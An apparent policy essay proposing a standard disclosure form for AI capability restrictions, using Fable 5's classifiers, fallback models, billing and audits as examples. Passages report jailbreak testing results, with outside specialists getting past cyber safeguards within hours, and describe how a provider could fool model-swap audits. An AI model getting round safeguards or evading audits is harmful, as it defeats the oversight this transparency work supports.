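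*Evaluation Cards* goes further with a working tool that covers 5,816 models and 101,843 results. It presents the same record differently to research and non-research readers. This would be useful for restrictions too, because a hospital and a security researcher need different parts of the same information. But these proposals are about reporting tests, and people affected by a restriction also need to know how to appeal it and when the developer will review it.

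### Twelve fields

| Field | What a reader can do with it | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tasks | Avoid relying on the model for them | Very fine detail shows where the boundary lies |
| Reason | Judge whether the restriction fits the danger | May reveal a kind of misuse nobody had considered |
| General method | Tell whether the ability is missing or blocked | Little, if it leaves out the design |
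| Products and users affected | Find a version that suits the work | May point attackers to the least protected product |
| Measured loss | Judge how much weaker the public version is | Shows thieves what the unrestricted version is worth |
| Collateral loss | Decide whether the model is good enough for nearby legitimate work | Little |
| False-positive rate | Estimate how often the filter will interrupt work | A low rate in one field may suggest a weak filter there |
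| Durability | Prepare for the ability's return | Helps attackers plan how much effort to spend |
| Outside checks | Decide how far to trust the other fields | Little, if it leaves out methods of attack |
| Appeals and trusted access | Correct a mistake or regain the ability | Helps impostors prepare applications |
| Review date | Plan a project and hold the developer to the date | Almost none |
| Change history | Match an old result to the restriction then in force | Shows attackers when to try again |

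Developers should list their safety and commercial reasons for a restriction separately. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic explains the restriction on AI development mainly as a way to avoid speeding up risky work. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, instead says that requests for this kind of work could help develop competing models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic may hold both reasons sincerely, but a programmer who reads only the guide will see only the commercial one.

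To explain how it removed or restricted a capability, a developer only needs to say whether it filtered the training data, used unlearning, trained the model to refuse, or put a classifier around it. Users then know whether trusted access could restore the capability.

A disclosure of the measured loss should give both versions' scores, the number of tasks and the rule for counting blocked requests. Developers and testers don't all use the same rule. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, blocked tasks scored zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but on most other tests a fallback model finished them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers of Fable 5 were similarly split. Some wanted a "pure" score without help from the fallback model, and others wanted a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks.

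Anthropic published one pair of scores for Fable 5.1 that would suit the form's field for collateral loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. As with the earlier Terminal-Bench scores, part of the gap may be intended, so the form should include the number of security tasks in the test.

Durability is hard to describe without helping attackers. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

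- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

A developer could publish the score of the most serious jailbreak it has repaired without describing the technique. It should also say how hard the testers tried. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. AISI's specialists, as described earlier, got answers to such requests within hours. Both results can be true, but a customer who saw only the first would think the safeguard much stronger than a customer who saw both.

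Giving each restriction a review date would build on existing practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an AI evaluation organisation, found that all twelve companies with published safety policies included provisions for updating them. The date would commit the developer to reconsidering the restriction, without requiring it to be lifted. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said only that it hoped to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible", which gives laboratories no date to plan around.

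### Who should see which parts

Bowen and colleagues suggested that companies give approved government bodies their test results from before and after safeguards, and also meet a minimum standard of public reporting. If security concerns prevented companies from publishing full results, they would at least say whether a model had crossed set thresholds. The table divides the form in a similar way and adds two audiences. Governments and auditors should also be able to see everything in the other columns.

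| Field | The public | Companies building on the model | Vetted researchers | Governments and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tasks | Subject, with clear examples of allowed and blocked work | Effects on common tasks in their industry | Samples of flagged requests | Complete rules |
| Reason | Short explanation | As for the public | Summary of the evidence | Full risk assessment |
| General method | Type of restriction | Effects on their product and settings | Enough detail to design tests | Full design |
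| Products and users affected | Complete list | Differences between platforms | As for companies | Criteria for flagging accounts |
| Measured loss | Scores on broad tests | As for the public | Detailed results and supervised tests | Access to the unrestricted version |
| Collateral loss and false positives | Rates by field | Rate in their own traffic | Requests labelled harmless or restricted | Original records |
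| Durability | Testers' effort and overall result | Warning if a change may affect them | Repaired weaknesses | Unrepaired weaknesses |
| Outside checks | Who checked what, when, and the conclusion | As for the public | Test methods | Full report |
| Appeals, review and changes | Procedure and dates | Advance notice where safe | Past versions for comparison | Decisions and error counts |

Thousands of companies may build on a popular model, and an attacker could easily register as one of them. A developer should therefore treat anything it tells all of them as public. It can still tell each company more about that company's own traffic, such as how often the classifier flags it.

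A detail is hazardous when an attacker can use it to work out what to try next. A list of virology requests that only just pass the classifier would be hazardous, because an attacker could copy their wording. A list of the documents that a data filter discarded would be too. The statement that Fable 5 restricts virology doesn't give an attacker this kind of help.

Test results can also help attackers if they are too detailed. The public can judge roughly how capable a model is from its score on a broad virology test. With separate scores for every step in making a weapon, an attacker could see where the model is most useful and where to look for other help. The Mythos 5 system card describes the model's strengths and weaknesses in broader terms. For example, expert testers praised its command of the scientific literature but found arithmetic errors in its chemistry. This helps readers understand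 Anthropic's judgement of the risk without giving attackers a plan.

Anthropic also published diagrams to explain why its classifiers block some harmless requests. They show a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The diagrams have no scale and no sample requests near the boundary, so users can learn that the margin exists without attackers learning where it ends.

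Some facts are safe to publish individually but risky together. A low false-positive rate in one narrow field could mean that the classifier is accurate or that it rarely flags anything there. If the developer also announced that it had just loosened the rules for that field, attackers would have a good reason to try that field first. Before publishing a new figure, the developer should have someone read it alongside everything already public.

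### Notices at the time of use

Most users will never read the form, so the notice has to tell them what matters at that moment. It could read:

> An automated filter flagged this request as biology research. Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answered it instead. The filter sometimes flags harmless requests. You can report a mistake or apply for professional access.

A message declining a request should not accuse the user. In its guide, Anthropic gives the sample message "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm," but acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger this response.

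Software that handles refusals needs the reason in a fixed form. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's API can return one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other harms. Some refusals have no category. Anthropic tells programmers not to rely on the accompanying explanation, because its wording can change. A company can count refusals by category to learn how often its own product triggers each type of restriction. The categories are broad enough to reveal little about the rules, which attackers could map more easily if each rule had its own code.

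The notice should come from the software around the model rather than from the model. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) examined whether conversational AI systems reveal that they are AI. Text systems explicitly instructed to hide this disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. If the model had to write the notice about restrictions, a company building an app could suppress it just as easily. The company would also decide whether to show its users a notice included in the API's response, so model developers may need to require companies to display it in their terms.

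Naming the fallback model is complicated because a fallback can outlast the request that caused it. If a company has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, the API stores the switch for about an hour and can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those later responses name the model that answered, but they don't include the marker for a new fallback. An app that looks only for the marker would tell the user only about the first switch, so the user might later ask an unrelated question without realising that the weaker model was still answering.

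Billing also affects whether a false positive is only a minor inconvenience for users. When Fable 5 launched, customers paid nothing for a refusal that came before any output. Anthropic has since begun charging for such refusals in three categories, including biology and frontier AI development, to deter people who probe the safeguards on a large scale. At Fable 5's normal input price, a biologist who submits a 100,000-token document would pay $1 for a refusal. An answer from the fallback model would cost extra.

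Anthropic says it charges in these categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" there. A low volume could mean that the classifier makes few mistakes, or that few people ask about the subject. Anthropic could clarify this by publishing the false positive rate. It could also refund customers who appeal successfully, while still charging attackers.

A separate credit covers part of the cost of switching models after a refusal. Companies often pay to store a processed copy of a long conversation, and a copy made for one model doesn't work for another. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that retrying the request on the fallback model costs the same as if the conversation had been with that model from the start. The credit doesn't refund any charge for the refused request.

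OpenAI's notices raise a different problem because its cybersecurity checks can limit whole accounts. If a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, one person's suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole company's access to the affected models. If the company does provide identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. Customers who need access restored before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

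OpenAI uses the same error code, "cyber_policy", for these suspensions and for single blocked requests from customers whose data it doesn't keep. A programmer who sees only the code can't tell whether to change the request or appeal the suspension. Separate codes would fix this without revealing anything about the detection rules.

### Dated changelogs

A changelog should record when each change took effect, whether it widened or narrowed the restriction, and how it affected users. For Fable 5's redeployment, an entry could read: "July 1, 2026: We widened the cybersecurity classifier after an outside report. We expect more false positives in routine coding and debugging, but have not published the size of the increase."

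Researchers also need access to earlier versions of a disclosure. Anthropic's June 11 revision of the Fable 5 system card replaced the original description of the hidden safeguard, so anyone interpreting an experiment from June 10 has to find the original wording elsewhere. An archive of earlier versions would solve this.

Anthropic announced its later changes to the cybersecurity and biology classifiers in separate posts and described the new billing rules in its guide for programmers. A user who wants the whole history has to piece these together. A single page for each restriction, linked from every notice, would be easier to use.

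The API could also attach the classifier's version number to each response, so researchers could separate results from before and after a change. Attackers would also see immediately when a new version appeared, so a developer might give the numbers to auditors right away and to the public after a few weeks.

### A completed form for Fable 5

The example below covers only Fable 5's biology and chemistry restriction, because the model's other restrictions need their own forms. It uses Anthropic's launch post, system card, August 7 biology update and September post on Fable 5.1. "Blank" means the answer is missing from the launch post and both later announcements.

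| Field | Public information up to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restricted tasks | At launch, almost all biology requests and most chemistry requests; since August, mainly professional research such as virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Reason | To stop well-resourced attackers using the model for dangerous biological research. Commercial reason: Blank |
| General method | Classifiers, with the ability still in the weights |
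| Products and users affected | General users of Fable 5; in the apps, a weaker model answers flagged requests; in the API, the customer must turn this on |
| Measured loss | Against the first fallback, Opus 4.8: 0.56 to 0.47 on virology questions with images, and 46.1% to 40.0% on hard biology data problems. Against the later fallback, Opus 5: Blank |
| Collateral loss | Blank |
| False-positive rate | Blank; Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the August update, without the starting rate |
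| Durability | A determined state might reach the ability, for instance by stealing the weights. Effort needed to get past the classifier: Blank |
| Outside checks | Outside experts tested the unrestricted model and commented on the new classifier rules. Outside test of the new classifier: Blank |
| Appeals and trusted access | Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals. Appeal against a single flag: Blank |
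| Review date | Blank |
| Change history | Narrower classifier announced August 7, 2026 |

A biologist can learn from this form what Anthropic restricts and why, but not how often the classifier will interrupt ordinary work or how much worse the answers will be. Anthropic could probably fill in several of the blanks without helping attackers. For example, it measured biology fallbacks before and after the August update, so it must have had the two rates behind the 85% figure.

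### How a true statement can mislead

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It later acknowledged that they had blocked almost all biology queries. Both statements can be true. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifier flagged every one, biologists would lose the model's full abilities, but the average could still stay below 5%.

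The figure also depends on what the developer counts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because test tasks differ from typical user sessions. Anthropic's number includes sessions in which the classifier correctly flagged a dangerous request, and it doesn't give the share of harmless requests it flagged. A practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief US nevertheless took it to mean "a roughly 5% false-positive rate".

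Anthropic's own descriptions of later improvements vary in a similar way. *Made with Fable 5.1* says in one place that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because interventions also include correct blocks. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic's decision to let users search for software flaws, so better detection doesn't account for all of it.

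The meaning of the 85% figure also changed. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Both statements may be correct. A disclosure form can prevent much of this confusion by requiring developers to state, with every percentage, what they counted, out of what total, for which users and over which dates. It should also separate improvements in accuracy from changes in the rules.

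### How an auditor could check a claim

The public can't check most of these numbers without the developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. It proposes audits in which independent experts use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims.

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier flags only 1% of harmless virology requests. An auditor would first confirm that the test system matches the one customers use by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights and the classifier, which will differ if anything has changed. The auditor, rather than the developer, would then draw a random sample of virology requests from the records. Biologists who didn't know the classifier's decisions would judge which requests were harmless. With 2,000 harmless requests and a true rate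 of 1%, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points.

Privacy protections can leave gaps in an auditor's sample. Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention, and plans a system in which customers store the records themselves. An auditor would need those customers' permission, or would have to report that the result doesn't cover them.

A claim that no hidden degradation exists requires a different check. The auditor could inspect the running software for altered prompts, steering vectors or added weights, then examine exactly how it processed a random sample of $n$ requests. If the system weakens a share $p$ of all requests, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

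$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an auditor finds no affected requests in a random sample of $n$, the 95% upper bound on the affected share is $p \approx 3/n$. Finding none in 10,000 requests therefore means the true share is probably below 0.03%, which was Anthropic's estimate for its original hidden safeguard. Anthropic expected that safeguard to affect a few organisations heavily, so the auditor should also sample requests from AI developers separately.

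Outsiders' methods for detecting a secret change of model have serious limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix answers from two models at random. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. The researchers evaluated it on 143,955 responses, using Qwen and Gemma models whose weights anyone can download. Only someone with access to Fable 5's weights could run the same test on Fable 5. An auditor might have that access, but even then, a slightly weakened Fable 5 could be harder to detect than a different model.

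To check a data filter, an auditor could search the final training text for the restricted subject to see how much the filter missed, and read a random sample of the text the developer discarded to see how much harmless material it removed. Measuring how much ability the model lost would still require a comparison model.

The auditor should publish a short statement even if the full report stays secret. It should give the exact claim, the version and dates of the test, the auditor's access, the result, and who paid. It should also disclose whether the developer could change or block publication, because *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A statement from CAISI that included the scope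 of its tests would be stronger evidence than a developer's summary.

An audit result applies only to the version the auditor tested. If Anthropic retrains a classifier after an audit, the error rate the auditor measured may no longer hold, so the changelog should mark which outside checks predate the change.
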